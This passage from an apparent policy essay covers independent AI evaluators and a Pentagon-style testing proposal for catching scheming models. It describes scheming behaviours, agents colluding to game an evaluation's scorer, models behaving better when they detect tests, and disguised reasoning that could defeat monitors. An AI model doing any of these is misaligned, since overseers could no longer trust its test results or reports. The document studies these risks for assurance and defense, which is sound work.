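Anthropic's terms give METR much of what an operational test agency has, including internal data and the freedom to publish a bad result. But neither company's arrangement has a legal basis. Each company invites its evaluator and can decide not to invite it again. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. An evaluator whose reputation comes from working inside the leading companies still has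 a reason to stay on good terms with them.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" that OpenAI set in August. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like the National Transportation Safety Board's in plane crash investigations, required by law after serious incidents. A statute would help, though the Pentagon test office lost most of its civilian posts in 2025 despite having one.

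The effort so far has been small. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment, could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

This practice also has the best direct evidence. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. These cases show that outsiders can find problems a company missed and can report an unwelcome opinion, but not how much Anthropic changed as a result.

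Access also isn't enough by itself. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. METR's November findings drew on about 15 interviews and a large amount of confidential data, so a second team would struggle to check them.

### A proposal built on defense test stages

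*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) explains how existing Pentagon test stages could handle *scheming*, in which a model pursues unintended goals and hides them. The stages were not designed for this danger. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. They wrote the memo after a White House plan directed the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to improve their AI assurance rules.

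Pentagon policy already requires AI to be reliable and governable, meaning that people can shut it off if it misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix would test reliability by checking whether a model does any of eight things: disable its oversight, copy itself to another computer, underperform on purpose, sabotage a task, secretly report information to outsiders, game its score, secretly gain access to restricted tools, or lie. They compare these tests to a background check, because the tests can turn up reasons to distrust a model but cannot prove that it is trustworthy.

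*Control evaluations* add a test of governability, and they assume that the background check on the model missed something. A team of human experts plays the part of a misbehaving model and tries to get past the monitors, access limits and approval steps around it. The result is useful only if the experts are at least as good at evading the controls as the model would be, and if the controls work as well in real use as they did in the test.

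Developmental testers would run both kinds of evaluation in a closed environment. Only models that did well would go on to operational testing, which would begin with unclassified, low-stakes work such as document automation and move gradually to more sensitive tasks. If a monitor flagged a suspicious answer during an operational test, testers would save that situation and send it back to developmental test, where they could run thousands of simulations of what the model might have done next. This return to developmental test improves on the usual defense sequence, which rarely goes back to an earlier stage.

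Agencies would set acceptable failure rates in the test plan before testing starts, and these would depend on the circumstances. Scheming might be tolerable if testers gave the model a harmful goal and pushed it hard, but intolerable if it was unprompted. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that nobody can yet justify a precise limit, and they suggest using the rates to identify clearly unacceptable results.

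Their most practical recommendation concerns other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used in mid-2025 to hire OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An agency could write limits on the failure rates into an agreement's success metrics and refuse a production contract to a vendor whose model exceeds them. This would require no new regulations, and the vendor would have a strong reason to cooperate. It would also cover custom models for classified networks, which outside researchers may never get to examine.

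The proposal fits defense practice well, but Pistillo and Stix ran no experiments with it, and Apollo would benefit from demand for the tests it specializes in. Three operational stages of two weeks each alone would also exceed the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models.

Testing can also miss rare failures. A model that shows no scheming in 10,000 independent tests could still scheme in as many as 0.03% of cases, or up to about 300 times a day on a platform that handles a million requests daily. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

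### What does not carry over

Established tests assume that a system has a bounded mission and behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Both assumptions hold for a torpedo but neither holds for a frontier model, and agents weaken most of the other assumptions as well.

Frontier models have no bounded mission, which mostly changes who can use the defense practices. A developer that releases a model to a billion people cannot test it with typical users in a stated setting, because there are too many kinds of users and settings, but a hospital or a Navy staff can do so once it has chosen a task. The developer is better placed to arrange withheld data, outside evaluators and retesting after each change to the model.

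A model that reacts to the test is harder to evaluate. METR's August report describes agents in an OpenAI evaluation that tried to learn how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents worked together for days to get the scorer to accept solutions they had not earned. A high score in such a test may show only that the agents understood the scoring.

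A model might also behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose it misleads its user in 1% of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. In 3,000 tests, evaluators would expect to catch it about 3 times, although it would mislead users about 30 times in 3,000 ordinary requests. Running more tests of the same kind would make evaluators more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

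People react to tests too. Sailors study before an inspection and may cut corners afterward, so navies hold surprise inspections. Evaluators can do something similar by mixing unmarked test cases into a model's ordinary work. They can also restore the model to the same state and repeat a situation a thousand times, which no inspector can do with a sailor.

However, making the test cases realistic enough is difficult. Pistillo and Stix warn that traps built to catch a scheming model need constant updating as models get better at recognizing evaluations.

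Another remedy is to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that, in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of this reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. Reviewing the written reasoning works only while it reflects what the model is doing, and a model that learned to reason in disguised language could defeat the review.

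### An assurance case for one use

Consider again the mine-warfare staff that wants a purchased language model to turn survey reports into a daily briefing on which channels are safe. The main claim of its assurance case might be: "This version of the model may draft the briefing, for an officer to approve, until June 30." That depends on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Can borrowed practices support it? |
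|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 95% of briefings name every uninspected contact | 59 flawless briefings from reports the vendor has never had | Yes |
| 2. This holds for every type of report the staff receives | 59 flawless briefings for each type | Yes, for the types tested |
| 3. The officer catches most omissions | Planted omissions in an exercise with ordinary watch officers | Yes, approximately |
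| 4. The model in use is the one that passed | A contract term on changes, and a fixed set of questions every morning | Mostly, though small changes could go unnoticed |
| 5. The model cannot open a channel by itself | Ordinary software tests of its permissions | Yes |
| 6. The model works equally well when nobody is testing it | Unmarked test reports mixed into daily work | Only in part |
| 7. The model has no hidden goal that would lead it to mislead the staff | Tests for scheming | No, since they can disprove the claim but not prove it |
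| 8. The model is reliable for anything else the staff asks | None | No |

The staff can use the first three claims to estimate the remaining risk. If 5% of briefings omit a contact and the officer catches 60% of those, about 7 faulty briefings a year will go uncaught. That may be too many for ships that rely on the briefing.

The staff could reduce the risk by having ordinary software copy the list of uninspected contacts from the survey database and letting the model write only the text around it. Claims 6 and 7 would then matter much less, because the model could no longer drop a contact from the list. It could still describe a contact as "probably a rock," so the officer should compare the text with the divers' reports.

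Claim 8 is best handled by limiting the approval to this briefing. The approval should also end early if the vendor replaces the model, the survey reports change format or the ships move to another sea. A named officer should be responsible for checking for these changes, and the commander who signs the approval should know that claims 6 and 7 remain open.

The same case would not justify letting the model both choose which databases to search and send out divers by itself. An officer would no longer approve each result, and the list of contacts would no longer come from ordinary software. The staff would have to rely much more on claims 6 and 7, and none of the seven practices can provide enough evidence for them.
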